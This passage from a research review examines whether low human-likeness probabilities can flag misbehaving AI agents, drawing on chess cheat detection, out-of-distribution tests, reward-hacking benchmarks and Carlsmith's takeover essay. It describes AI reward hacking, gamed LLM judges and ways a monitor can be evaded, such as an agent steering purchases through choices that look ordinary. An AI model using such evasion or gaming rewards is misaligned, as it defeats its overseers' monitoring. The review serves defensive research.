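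Centaur, the tuned model that Binz and colleagues tested, avoids this problem because it learned from people's recorded choices, and at least some of what it learned seems to be general. But predicting people better than a base model does not show that its probabilities are accurate, especially the small ones. The bargaining decisions that Shapira and colleagues studied are also a weak test of small probabilities. When a person can only accept or reject an offer, both options are usually fairly common, so even a very large set of such decisions contains little information about actions that people take one time in 10,000. A server command or a paragraph of text has vastly more alternatives, and nearly all of them are rare.

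### Catching cheats at chess

Chess sites have a problem very close to this field's, since they have to judge from a player's moves whether a person or a machine chose them. *How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?* (Keren, 2026) reports that Chess.com, which has about 200 million members, closes around 100,000 accounts a month for breaking its fair-play rules.

Early research on detecting cheating in chess compared players' moves with the first choices of a strong chess program, or engine. On its own, this comparison can mislead, because a player can often match the engine just by reaching easy positions, such as those where anyone would recapture a queen. The computer scientist Kenneth Regan and his collaborators therefore developed statistical models of how fallible players choose moves, which account for the difficulty of the position and the strength of the player. Investigators can use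 such a model to compare a player's results with what an honest player of the same rating would achieve in the same positions. Keren suggests models like Maia as a further baseline. Play is then suspicious if it differs systematically from how people in general play or from how the player has played in the past.

In chess cheat detection, a move that people rarely play is suspicious mainly if an engine would play it, and investigators can run an engine to check. A beginner's bizarre queen blunder is also improbable, but it doesn't suggest cheating. A general safety flag lacks this check because developers who monitor an AI agent usually have no comparable model of the misconduct they are looking for.

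Evidence also accumulates over many moves. In *Learning Models of Individual Behavior in Chess*, the personal models identified players from 100 games with 95% accuracy even without the first ten half-moves, but from ten games with only 47%. The paper derives a general bound. If a player's own model is correct more often than other people's models by a fraction ε, then the number of moves needed to pick the right one of n players with a probability of at least 1 − δ is no more than about

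(24/ε²) × [ln n + ln(1/δ)].

For 400 players, a relative advantage of 10% and a success rate of 90%, the bound is just under 20,000 moves. Far fewer are enough in practice, but halving the advantage still quadruples the bound, so small differences in behaviour are detectable only if they persist over many moves.

Keren's experiment shows why a careful chess cheat would not need an engine's help for long. Two copies of Stockfish, both weakened to a rating of 1500, played each other, and White could receive a limited number of moves from a full-strength copy. Without help, White scored 0.51 points per game, counting a draw as half a point. One assisted move at a random moment hardly changed this. When a program chose the moment by comparing the benefit of help now with the expected benefit of waiting, one move raised the average score to 0.71 and two raised it to 0.82. People are worse than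 weakened engines at converting an advantage, so Keren estimates that a human cheat would score about 0.63 with one assisted move, which is still a large gain.

A rough calculation indicates how hard such cheating is to detect from averages. Suppose a player makes 300 moves over ten games and would normally agree with the engine on half of them, with a standard deviation of about 9 moves. The player cheats twice per game, in positions where an honest player would find the engine's move one time in five. This adds 16 agreements on average, which is less than two standard deviations. About 3% of honest players would match the engine that often by luck, so a site that checked a million honest players at this threshold would accuse around 30,000 of them. Flagging single moves might work better, if the assisted moves look strange enough. But a cheater could use a model of human play to pick engine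 moves that look natural, and *Learning Models of Individual Behavior in Chess* warns that its personal models could help people evade detection in this way.

Machine moves can also contaminate the records of human play. Johnson removed test positions from accounts that Lichess labels as bots, which had made up about 2.3% of the positions for players rated above 2200. If a model learned from games with that share of bots, a move that every bot plays and no person does could receive an estimate of around 2%, far too high to be flagged. Undetected cheats have the same effect but carry no label. A base model trained on text written by other AI systems would have the same problem.

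Because so many false alarms are possible, a statistical result is better as a reason to investigate than as a verdict. A wrong accusation can damage a career, and the 2022 dispute between Magnus Carlsen and Hans Niemann led to a lawsuit. A human reviewer can consider evidence that a move model does not receive and ask the player for an explanation.

An experiment with chess programs suggests that how much a reviewer adds depends on more than expertise. In *Modeling the Centaur*, a paper about human-machine teams (not the language model Centaur), Shoresh and Loewenstein (2025) paired Maia with a version of Leela of similar strength. Whenever the two disagreed on a move, a third program chose between them. Against a common opponent, Maia alone scored 0.40 per game and Leela 0.35. With a shallow version of Stockfish as the judge, the team scored 0.48. A much stronger version that looked 15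 moves deep raised this only to 0.50, perhaps because it judged each move as if an expert would play the rest of the game. With a judge trained on the results of the team's earlier games, the team scored 0.54, even though this judge did not receive the two programs' proposed moves as input. With an approximate oracle that simulated how each game would continue, the team scored 0.80. The human-like model and the machine evidently disagreed on many decisions where a good choice was valuable, but even a very strong chess engine often failed to make that choice.

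## What a low probability does and does not show

When a system makes many choices in a row, their probabilities multiply. Suppose a text involves 100 choices, and people are equally likely to pick any of ten options at each one. Every possible text then has a probability of 10^-100, however ordinary it is. A threshold that flags texts with a probability below 1 in 10,000 would flag every text with more than four such choices.

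### Surprisal compared with expected surprisal

The remedy is to compare an action's surprisal with the average surprisal of human actions in the same situation. This average is the entropy of the human policy,

H(s) = −Σ h(a | s) ln h(a | s), summed over all actions a,

and the useful quantity is the excess over it:

excess surprisal of a = −ln h(a | s) − H(s).

In the example with 100 choices, every text has a surprisal of 230 nats. The expected surprisal is also 230 nats, so the excess is zero.

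The correction also separates single actions that have the same probability. Administrators with a full disk nearly always delete temporary files or ask the server's owner, so their expected surprisal is only 0.5 nats. The command to switch off the audit log has a surprisal of 9.2 nats, an excess of 8.7, which is more than 15 times the standard deviation of human surprisal in that situation. If the agent instead has to name a backup file, and people would choose any of 10,000 names equally often, its choice also has a surprisal of 9.2 nats, but the excess is zero and the choice needs no extra scrutiny.

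A single bad action is easier to detect by calculating the excess for each step than for the whole session. If human surprisal has a standard deviation of 1 nat at each of 400 independent steps, the total varies by about 20 nats by chance, so an extra 8.7 nats from one command would go unnoticed in the total. But checking each step gives 400 chances of a false alarm. The total is better for finding a small, persistent change of habit, because an excess of 0.2 nats at every step adds up to 80 nats, or four standard deviations.

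Surprisal can also be suspiciously low. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, discuss a coin that lands heads 75% of the time. The most probable sequence of 100 tosses is all heads, which is about 850 billion times as probable as any particular sequence of 75 heads and 25 tails. But all heads is still very unlikely to occur, because there are about 2.4 × 10^23 sequences with 75 heads and 25 tails. The all-heads sequence has a surprisal of 29 nats, while the expected value is 56. An agent that wrote the same harmless log entry a thousand times would also have unusually low surprisal, because each repetition is easy to predict from the ones before.

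Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) turned the comparison into a statistical test in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*. A source's "typical set" is the set of outcomes whose surprisal is close to the expected value, and it contains almost everything the source produces. The test rejects one or more new examples if their average surprisal is too far above or below the expected value. The researchers set the threshold by repeatedly drawing samples from data held out of training and measuring how far the samples' average surprisal strayed from the expected value by chance.

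Results were markedly better when the expected surprisal came from real training examples rather than the model's own samples. The same is probably true of a human-likeness flag, since a model with wrong probabilities for people's actions will also have the wrong entropy. Recorded human actions avoid this problem, but only if there are enough of them from similar situations.

### Unfamiliar data can look probable

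In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) found that image models can rate unfamiliar data as more probable than familiar data. They trained Glow, a model that gives an exact likelihood for any image, on one set of images and then scored images from another. The scores below are surprisals in bits, divided by the number of values that make up an image.

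| Training images | New images of the same kind | Unfamiliar images |
|---|---|---|
| Clothing | 2.96 | 1.83 (handwritten digits) |
| Animals and vehicles | 3.46 | 2.39 (house numbers) |

An image in the second row consists of 3,072 values, so the gap adds up to about 3,300 bits per image. A rule that flagged improbable images would flag frogs and trucks before house numbers, even though the model was trained on frogs and trucks and not on house numbers. The researchers found the same pattern in two other kinds of image model. However, a model trained on house numbers did not assign higher probability to animals and vehicles than to house numbers.

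There are several explanations. The 2019 paper attributes the failure to typicality. In a high-dimensional space, the point of highest density can be one that the model almost never produces, just as the coin almost never gives 100 heads. *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2020) argues that models like Glow mainly learn the relations between neighbouring pixels, which are similar in all sorts of pictures.

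Zhang and colleagues think the models are wrong, and they show how small the error can be. Suppose people are equally likely to write any of a million texts, and a model moves 1% of its probability evenly to 10,000 texts that nobody would write. Each of those 10,000 then has a probability of 1 in a million, slightly more than each real text. The average surprisal of real text rises by 0.01 nats, so the error would hardly show up in an ordinary test of the model.

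Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, blame the background. Handwritten digits are mostly black, black pixels are easy to predict, and the likelihood of an image closely followed its share of black pixels. Their remedy uses a second model, trained on copies of the same data in which they had randomly changed some of the values, often between 10% and 20%. This destroys the shapes but preserves the general statistics. The score is then

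ln [p(x) / p₀(x)],

where p is the original model and p₀ the background model. Whatever both models predict equally well cancels out.

The ratio raised the AUROC from 9% to 99% with clothing as the familiar data and digits as the unfamiliar data, and from under 10% to 93% with animals and vehicles against house numbers. Ren and colleagues also tried it on bacterial DNA, a more realistic test because biologists keep discovering new bacteria. There, the raw likelihood depended heavily on how many of the letters in a sequence were G or C, and the ratio raised the AUROC only from 63% to 76%. Ren and colleagues had also tuned the background model on examples of other unfamiliar data. A developer worried about an unknown kind of misconduct does not have such examples.

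For language, a base model can supply the background. *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector* (2024) compares a text's probability under a model tuned on familiar material with its probability under the original model, and reports that this detects unfamiliar text surprisingly well. A 2026 survey, *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models*, describes the method as using the original model's broad knowledge of unfamiliar text. For the agent with the full disk, a developer could tune a base model on administrators' command histories. Much of any command is syntax, which both versions predict well, so the ratio of their probabilities would mostly reflect whether administrators use that command.

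### No test works against every alternative

Every remedy so far assumes something about the unfamiliar data. *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection* (2022) points out that several detectors amount to a likelihood ratio with a stand-in for the unknown source. (OOD means "out of distribution", or from a different source than the training data.) A theorem by Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson guarantees that no other test catches more unfamiliar data at the same rate of false alarms, but only if the stand-in is right.

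Zhang and colleagues prove that this cannot be avoided when a test judges only one sample. Under a mild technical condition, for any score calculated from a sample, there is some other source on which the test does no better than guessing, even if the tester knows the familiar source perfectly. For surprisal, such sources are easy to construct. Suppose a purchasing agent can choose among ten equally good suppliers, and people spread their orders evenly. If the agent always picks the supplier with a hidden tie to its developer, each choice still has a probability of 1 in 10, the same as any person's choice. The surprisal of every order equals the expected surprisal, so neither a simple threshold nor the typicality test will ever flag the agent. Counting the orders per supplier would reveal the pattern, but someone must think to count them.

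Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, use Bayes' rule to explain the difficulty. The probability that a sample x came from elsewhere depends on the ratio p(x | elsewhere) / p(x), and a model of the familiar data gives only the denominator. So a better model of that data can be a worse detector of samples from elsewhere.

In their example, familiar values follow a bell curve centred on 0 and unfamiliar ones follow a curve of the same width centred on 2. A perfect model of the familiar values gives −2 and +2 the same probability, although +2 is far more likely to be unfamiliar, and it has an AUROC of 86%. A badly wrong model, centred far to the left, gives values a lower probability the further right they lie, and has an AUROC of 92%. Zhang and colleagues found a similar effect with images. A partly trained copy of a model separated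 the model's own pictures from photographs of celebrities slightly better than the original did, at 98% against 96%.

Most of the paper by Li and colleagues is about classifiers, whose low confidence is another popular warning sign. In one test, a language model judging how two sentences relate was right 96% of the time on familiar material. A threshold that accepted 95% of familiar examples also accepted more than 92% of examples from two other datasets.

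A further objection applies only to continuous data such as images. Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, show that rewriting the same data in different coordinates can reverse which points have high density, even for a perfect model. The proof does not carry over to text, because text consists of discrete tokens, which have probabilities rather than densities. But text has a similar problem, because people can phrase one action in many ways. If administrators ask the server's owner for advice in a fifth of cases but never twice in the same words, each message is extremely improbable as text while the action is common. The developer has to decide whether the flag should measure the probability of the text or of the action.

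*Trust The Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) uses embeddings, lists of numbers that represent meaning, instead of text probabilities. Without learning from any harmful examples, its system converts about 40,000 harmless prompts into embeddings and flags a new prompt if it lies too far from its harmless neighbours. On OffensEval, a collection of offensive posts, the system flagged 2.0% of harmless prompts when set to catch 95% of harmful ones, compared with 75.2% for the best competing system.

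The comparison is probably too favourable. The harmful examples came from one collection and the harmless ones from others, mostly instructions to chatbots, so the system may have partly learned to tell social media posts from instructions. Ganguly and colleagues do report that it wrongly refused far fewer harmless requests on a benchmark designed to provoke such refusals. Their central assumption is that attacks must deviate from natural language. This is plausible for prompts that exploit a quirk of a model, but a polite request for something harmful can be written in natural language.

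### Machine text is more predictable than human text

Text by current AI systems is often less human-like when a language model gives it a high probability. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) searched for the continuation of a passage that a language model rated most probable, and got bland, repetitive text. Continuations written by people were less probable, and their probability varied more from word to word, partly because people tend not to state the obvious.

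The effect persists in models less crude than those of that time. Smirnov (2026), in *Amplifying, Not Learning*, compared text from commercial AI systems of 2025 with professional human writing of the same length. Between 74% and 98% of the machine texts were more predictable than the median human text. A developer who used a base model to estimate human-likeness and flagged the least probable texts would flag the professionals' writing first.

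Software that detects machine-written text relies on the same difference but flags the predictable texts. DetectGPT, which Mitchell and colleagues introduced in 2023, makes small changes to a passage and measures how far its probability falls. According to *Simplex-Optimized Hybrid Ensemble for Large Language Model Text Detection* (2025), generated text tends to lie near a local peak in probability, so most changes make it less probable. A later version, Fast-DetectGPT, compares each token with the alternatives the model predicts in its place. Binoculars, by Hans and colleagues (2024), divides the text's average surprisal under one language model by the average surprisal that model would assign to a second model's predictions. Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars both compare a text's surprisal with its expected surprisal, which allows for some subjects being harder to predict than others.

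Smirnov tested how much this correction matters for human writers. The table shows how often each score rated a human-written formal text as more machine-like than an informal one. A score unaffected by formality would give 50%.

| Score | Formal text rated more machine-like |
|---|---|
| Average rank of the tokens among the model's predictions | 90.7% |
| Share of tokens that were the model's first choice | 87.0% |
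| Average surprisal | 67.5% |
| Binoculars | 45.4% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 32.8% |

The uncorrected scores penalise people for writing carefully. According to Smirnov, this happens because the scores use only half of a likelihood ratio. They measure how well a text fits a language model but do not divide by how probable the text would be from a human writer. Binoculars comes close to neutral, while Fast-DetectGPT seems to overcorrect, rating the informal writer as more machine-like in two pairs out of three.

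Detectors trained on labelled examples have the same weakness. One gave formal essays by native English speakers a median 99.5% chance of being machine-written, but gave a median of 10.5% to AI text generated at a high temperature, which makes improbable words more common. When Smirnov raised the temperature for 100 machine texts that the detector had caught, 86 passed as human. Correcting the grammar of essays by non-native speakers made them look more machine-like.

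Smirnov argues that none of the thresholds or training methods he tried solves this, because predictability is also the only signal that still works on text from an unfamiliar AI system. To catch 90% of such text, the detector had to flag 69% of formal human writing from a collection it had not trained on. That share was much lower for collections it had trained on. None of 56 publicly available detectors was both fair to formal writers and good at recognising text from new systems.

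Other work supports the view that machine text is unusually uniform. *Human Texts Are Outliers* (2025) finds that machine texts form a compact cluster while human texts are scattered, and proposes treating human writing as the anomaly. *When Detection Fails* (2025), a study of social media posts, reports that likelihood scores typically work best when the scoring model is also the model that wrote the text. Someone who does not know which model wrote a text cannot deliberately choose the matching scorer. Paraphrasing can also defeat several kinds of detector without changing a text's meaning.

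A developer who monitors an agent is in a better position, because they know the agent wrote the output and can see its probabilities. The ratio π(a | s) / h(a | s) is large for actions that the agent favours and people do not, and it also appears in the KL divergence. A large ratio shows only that the agent differs from people, so an agent that always uses the correct date format would also get a high score.

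### Most alarms are false when harm is rare

Even a flag that is much more likely to go off for a harmful action than for a harmless one can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose an agent takes 1,000,000 actions, of which 100 are harmful, and a flag catches 60% of the harmful ones and marks 1% of the rest. It raises 60 real alarms and 9,999 false ones, so only 0.6% of about 10,060 alarms are real. Bayes' rule gives the same result in terms of odds:

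odds of harm after a flag = odds of harm before × P(flag | harmful) / P(flag | harmless).

The odds of a real problem start at 1 to 9,999, and the flag multiplies them by 60. It would have to multiply them by almost 10,000 for half of the alarms to be real.

| Method | Real alarms | False alarms | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 60%, marks 1% of harmless actions | 60 | 9,999 | 0.6% |
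| Catches 95%, marks 2% | 95 | 19,998 | 0.5% |
| Catches 60%, marks 0.01% | 60 | 100 | 38% |
| First method, then a second check that passes on 90% of real alarms and 1% of false ones | 54 | 100 | 35% |

The second row uses the rates that Ganguly and colleagues reported for OffensEval. This method catches many more harmful actions than the first, but a slightly smaller share of its alarms are real. When harm is this rare, the false alarm rate matters more to reviewers than the detection rate.

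The first method can still be useful despite these figures. Reviewers who checked 10,060 actions at random would find one harmful action on average, while those who checked the 10,060 flagged actions would find 60. At five minutes per action, checking the flagged actions takes about 840 hours, compared with more than 83,000 hours for checking everything.

However, human reviewers might miss most of the 60. If they did no better than Anthropic's testers, they would stop about eight, and a queue in which 167 of every 168 alarms are false could make them even less attentive. Adding an automated check that takes little compute before human review would shorten the queue to about 154 alarms, as the last row shows. This works only if the check uses different evidence from the flag, because a second measure of how unusual an action is will tend to repeat the flag's mistakes.

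The false alarm rate may also change once the system is in use. One of Smirnov's detectors was set to flag 1% of human texts, but it flagged 40% of formal student essays. Suppose that one in 20 of an agent's harmless actions is of a kind its developer did not test, and that the flag marks 40% of these. False alarms then rise from about 10,000 to about 29,500, and only 0.2% of all alarms are real. A developer should therefore measure the rate separately for each kind of work the agent does, and again when the work changes.

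### Harmful actions can be human-like, and safe ones need not be

The 60% in the example assumes that most harmful actions are improbable for a person. But people lie, flatter, steal and text while driving, and an accurate model of people may rate such actions as ordinary. When a harmful action is as common among people as other actions in the same situation, a flag multiplies the odds of harm by about one, so it provides almost no evidence of harm. Some misconduct by real agents looks like ordinary human behavior.

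The reverse question is whether a system has to be human-like to be safe. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, argues that it does not. He is answering the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two researchers who think that building superintelligent AI with current methods would lead to human extinction. Carlsmith reconstructs their argument in four steps:

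1. Current methods produce AI systems with a tangle of strange drives that happened to earn high reward in training.
2. What such a system wants most is a world that people would consider worthless.
3. A superintelligent system could take over the world and get what it wants.
4. So if people build superintelligence with anything like current methods, it will create a worthless world.

Carlsmith has some doubts about the first step. Language models learn from a vast amount of human writing before any training on rewards, so they have concepts such as honesty and helpfulness early enough for these to shape their motives. Evolution could not shape human motives through the concept of genetic fitness, because humans acquired that concept only recently. He also complains that pessimists count strange behaviour by AI systems as evidence but not the many cases in which the systems behave well in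 new situations. Still, he thinks it quite plausible that the motives of AI systems are and will remain alien.

His main objection is to the claim that alien motives lead to disaster. He accepts that an AI system with unlimited power and slightly wrong long-term goals would ruin the world. But he points out that this is equally true of human-like goals with small flaws, so making the system more human would not fix the problem. Developers should instead aim for systems that follow instructions and refuse to seize power. This refusal would be based on the action itself, not its results. A person who does not lie will refuse to lie now even if this means telling five lies later, and an AI system could refuse to resist a shutdown in the same way.

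Carlsmith thinks motives of this kind do not have to be free of errors, because they need to work only in the situations the system meets and only well enough to prevent dangerous actions. Image classifiers can be reliable enough for practical use even though they make mistakes that no person would make on pictures designed to fool them. Developers can also limit the system's opportunities for dangerous actions, so that its motives do not have to withstand every temptation.

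Carlsmith acknowledges the main difficulty for this reply, which is that people also want AI systems that pursue long-term results with determination. A system that has to make money without breaking the law will earn more if it finds a harmful method that its prohibitions do not cover. The better it is at searching for methods, the more complete the prohibitions have to be. The analogy with image classifiers doesn't address this, because a classifier does not search for ways around its own rules. Carlsmith, who was about to join Anthropic when he wrote the essay, calls relying on the refusals of alien systems smarter than people "extremely dangerous". He disagrees with Yudkowsky and Soares over whether failure is nearly certain, and he is more hopeful about systems of intermediate ability that could help with safety research.

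Carlsmith does not discuss human-likeness estimates, but if he is right, an agent could do many things that people never do and still refuse every dangerous action. A flag would then mostly interrupt unusual but harmless actions. He does concede that human-like motives have a safety advantage, because people can better predict how they will apply in a new situation. Developers' expectations are therefore least reliable for an agent's unusual actions, which is a reason to check those actions even if few turn out to be harmful.

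## Controlled tests: comparing a policy with a trusted one

In a simulation, researchers can measure how well a policy really performs, even if it learned from a flawed reward. They can then check whether bad policies differ more than good ones from a trusted policy, meaning one whose behaviour somebody has judged acceptable. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) introduced a benchmark for this purpose, called Polynomaly.

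### Policies trained on flawed rewards

Four of the benchmark's five tasks use a traffic simulator, in which cars merge onto a highway or pass through a bottleneck. Most of the cars follow a standard formula for human driving, and the trained policy sets the acceleration of the rest. The designers want short commutes, but in one task they reward average speed instead. In that task, small networks learned to merge by slowing the other cars slightly. Larger networks learned to stop their cars on the ramp, because a car that never merges doesn't slow the highway traffic. This raised the average speed, since far more cars are on the highway than on the ramp, but it also lengthened the average commute, because the passengers on the ramp were stuck.

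In the fifth task, the policy tightens, relaxes or maintains social distancing rules during a simulated COVID epidemic. The flawed reward leaves out political cost, and a larger network learned to impose strict rules before the public could see much sign of infection.

In several tasks the bad behaviour appeared suddenly as the networks grew, so it was hard to predict from the good behaviour of smaller networks. Pan and colleagues therefore wanted a detector they could apply to each policy separately. They collected 74 policies, and one researcher labelled each as acceptable or problematic by comparing its true reward with those of the others. They left out the ambiguous cases, which makes the test easier than real monitoring.

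For each task, the detector also received a trusted policy, which was a small or medium-sized trained network rather than a person. In the task that rewards average speed, this network had a single hidden layer of four units. The simulator contained a formula for human driving, but the benchmark did not use it as the reference. Polynomaly therefore tests whether distance from an acceptable policy reveals misconduct, and its results apply to human-likeness only by analogy.

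### Two distances between policies

KL divergence is awkward for this comparison because it becomes infinite if a policy ever does something that the trusted policy never does. Pan and colleagues used two distances that have a maximum. Let P be the unknown policy's action probabilities in some situation, Q the trusted policy's, and M the average of the two. Then

Jensen-Shannon divergence = ½ D(P ‖ M) + ½ D(Q ‖ M),

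Hellinger distance = ½ Σ [√P(a) − √Q(a)]², summed over all actions a.

(Many textbooks call the second quantity the squared Hellinger distance.) Both are zero for identical policies.

Suppose a car on the ramp can only drive on or stop. The trusted policy stops 10% of the time and the unknown policy 90%, so M gives each action a 50% probability. D(P ‖ M) is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.37 nats. D(Q ‖ M) is the same by symmetry, so the average of the two is also 0.37 nats. The Hellinger distance is (√0.9 − √0.1)² = 0.40. The table shows two other cases.

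| Trusted policy stops | Unknown policy stops | Jensen-Shannon | Hellinger | KL divergence D(P ‖ Q) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 0.37 | 0.40 | 1.76 |
| 0.01% | 10% | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.60 |
| never | always | 0.69 | 1.00 | infinite |

In the second row, the unknown policy stops a thousand times as often as the trusted one, yet both bounded distances are only about 5% of their maximum. These distances give less weight than KL divergence to actions the trusted policy almost never takes, and those are the actions a human-likeness flag is meant to catch.

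To get one score per policy, Pan and colleagues ran the unknown policy several times. At every tenth step in traffic, and at every step in the epidemic, they measured the distance between its action probabilities and the trusted policy's in the same situation. The score was either the mean of these distances or their range, the largest minus the smallest. These two scores can rank policies in opposite orders. If a policy differs from the trusted one by 0.05 at each of 27 steps, its mean is 0.05 and its range is zero. If another is identical at 26 steps and differs by 0.9 at the other, its mean is 0.03 and its range is 0.9.

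### No distance worked on every task

The table shows the AUROC of three detectors.

| Task | Policies (problematic) | Mean Jensen-Shannon | Mean Hellinger | Range of Hellinger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merging, one goal given too little weight | 10 (7) | 81.0% | 81.0% | 76.2% |
| Merging, speed measured only near the merge | 16 (9) | 74.6% | 74.6% | 57.1% |
| Merging, speed rewarded instead of short commutes | 23 (7) | 52.7% | 55.4% | 71.4% |
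| Bottleneck, one goal given too little weight | 12 (9) | 88.9% | 88.9% | 74.1% |
| Epidemic, political cost ignored | 13 (6) | 45.2% | 59.5% | 88.1% |

Every detector fell below 60% on at least one task. The mean Jensen-Shannon detector did best on the bottleneck task but worse than guessing on the epidemic task, where the range detector had its best result. A developer who doesn't yet know what is wrong with the reward has no obvious way to choose between them.

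The samples are also very small. With nine problematic and three acceptable policies at the bottleneck, 88.9% means the detector ranked 24 of 27 pairs correctly. Each acceptable policy appears in nine of those pairs, so changing one acceptable policy's score could move the result by up to 33 percentage points. The 45.2% for the epidemic is 19 of 42 pairs, which is hard to distinguish from guessing.

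Pan and colleagues also report each detector's best F-1 score, which combines the share of flagged policies that are problematic with the share of problematic policies that the detector flags. In the first merging task, all three detectors reached 0.824. Flagging all ten policies would give the same score, because seven of them are problematic.

### Why the same distance can succeed and fail

Pan and colleagues do not explain the differences between tasks, but the set-up suggests some causes, including timing. The bad epidemic policy tightens the rules earlier than an acceptable one would, and the two may well agree on most other days. A mean over 200 days would dilute a few days of disagreement, but the range would preserve them, which would fit the range detector's 88.1%.

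Acceptable policies can also be far from the trusted one. A network with four units probably drives crudely, so some of the 16 acceptable policies in that task may differ from it as much as the seven problematic ones do. Other simulations support this. In *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026) trained policies for simulated robots on data without reward hacking, then froze some of them. The frozen policies did substantially worse than those that kept learning from the true reward. Good policies had therefore also moved away from the safe starting point, so distance alone does not distinguish improvement from hacking.

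Finally, small differences in action can add up to a large difference in outcome. A car that brakes slightly early at each step may miss its gap and stop, although no single step looks odd. Once it has stopped beside dense traffic, the trusted policy might also keep it there, so the distance between the two policies' actions could be small when the harm is greatest. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) recommends comparing occupancy measures instead, which record how often each policy reaches each situation and takes each action there. This comparison would count the time the car spends on the ramp. It requires data on the situations both policies reach, which is easy to collect in a simulator but may be expensive or dangerous to collect for an agent on a company's servers.

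Language-model agents show a similar pattern. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) used the model from before reward training to score the trained agent's actions on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. Individual actions remained plausible under the earlier model. The study therefore also sums the log ratio of the two models' probabilities over the whole task, to capture the combined effect of many slight preferences. It examines what agents gain from training, not whether they cheat, but a per-action flag based on the earlier model would probably have caught little of what this agent had learned.

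### Outliers inside a reward model

For language models, researchers have also measured distance between the meanings of answers rather than between action probabilities. In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model called InfoRM to predict which of two answers human raters would prefer. InfoRM compresses each answer into a short list, typically of 128 or 256 numbers, and training penalises any information in the list that does not help predict preferences.

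The reference is a model trained on demonstrations, before any training on rewards. Miao and colleagues collect its answers and calculate the average μ of their lists and the covariance matrix Σ, which records how much the numbers vary and how they vary together. A new answer with the list s then gets a squared Mahalanobis distance of

D²(s) = (s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ).

If the numbers are uncorrelated, computing D² means dividing each number's deviation from its average by its standard deviation, squaring the results and adding them up. A deviation of a given size therefore counts for more in a number that varies little among ordinary answers. If ordinary answers follow a bell curve in every direction, D² follows a chi-squared distribution, which gives the probability of a value at least that large. The test flags an answer when this probability is below 1%. With 128 numbers, D² averages 128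 for ordinary answers, and the threshold is about 168.

Miao and colleagues applied the test to four language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, using prompts from 15 datasets. Among the trained models' answers, those that showed reward hacking lay much further from the reference than the rest, which mostly overlapped with it. During training with an ordinary reward model, the share of outliers stayed low at first and then rose sharply. Using this rise as a signal to stop training produced better models than using a KL penalty. This is one of the more encouraging results for the general idea because it covers several models and many kinds of prompt.

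The choice of distance and representation mattered a great deal. With plain Euclidean distance, the groups overlapped heavily, and in the internal space of an ordinary reward model, outliers did not reliably correspond to reward hacking. The researchers also removed outlying reference answers before estimating the spread, so the test may flag more than 1% of ordinary answers.

The correct labels are less certain here than in a simulation, because GPT-4 labeled which answers were hacks. Its instructions listed only severe repetition, overcautious refusals of harmless requests, and straying from the question. It is not surprising that such conspicuous faults produce outliers. The labels did not cover persuasive falsehoods or flattery, which are closer to ordinary human writing. The reference was also not human, since its demonstrations came from ShareGPT, a collection of users' conversations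 with ChatGPT.

### The test that nobody seems to have run

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have tested a base model's probability by itself as a detector of reward hacking. *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) would be the obvious place for such a test. It combined examples from eleven public datasets and evaluated six language models as judges on 5,021 transcripts, asking each to estimate the chance that a transcript showed reward hacking. Their AUROC ranged from 82% to 96%. The four strongest judges that completed every dataset were 11 to 16 percentage points less accurate on two collections of long transcripts with tool use than on the rest.

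Anyone with a downloadable base model could calculate the surprisal of the same transcripts and compare the results. The judges performed well, but surprisal might still be useful if it caught hacks they missed. The comparison would have to correct for transcript length and for how predictable each task is.

The test with the most similar method is in *How Reliable Are Explanations of Language Models That Detect Insider Threats?* (2026), which uses simulated records of office workers, some of whom act against their employer. A language model tuned on harmless records scores each worker's day by the average surprisal per token of that day's record. According to the study, a high score means only that the model predicted the text badly, not that the worker had malicious intent.

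Some evidence suggests that language models internally represent reward hacking as strange. *U-Space* (2026) compared 100 pairs of answers to the same tasks, one honest and one using a trick such as keyword stuffing or fabricated citations. It translated the difference between the models' internal states into words, which included "bizarre" for one model and "fake" for another. A measure built from such words also worked on tricks that had not been used to find them. But a model can represent a text as bizarre without giving it a low probability, so this is at most a reason to run the missing test.

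Other evidence suggests the test might work less well than hoped. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, trained a small language model to solve mathematics problems, with another language model judging its answers. Some judges accept absurd answers, such as a lone opening brace. Lyu and colleagues studied 14 such tricks, which the original model used in only 19 of 174,760 answers, too rarely for training to reinforce them. So they added the tricks to the model's fine-tuning data at different rates before training it on the judge's verdicts.

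In all 12 of the main runs in which the model came to exploit a trick, the first one was the trick with the highest value of

how often the starting model used it × how often the judge accepted it.

The first factor alone predicted which tricks the model would exploit with an AUROC of 85% in the core experiments. Training therefore tended to reinforce tricks that were already fairly common in the starting model. The published figures imply that every trick exploited in the main runs made up at least 0.75% of the starting model's answers, so a flag for behaviour rarer than 1 in 1,000 in that model would have missed them all. In the original model, however, the 14 tricks had a combined frequency of about 1 in 9,200, so the same flag would have caught them. A developer should therefore use a reference model from before any training that could have taught the model to cheat.

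### Training against a detector

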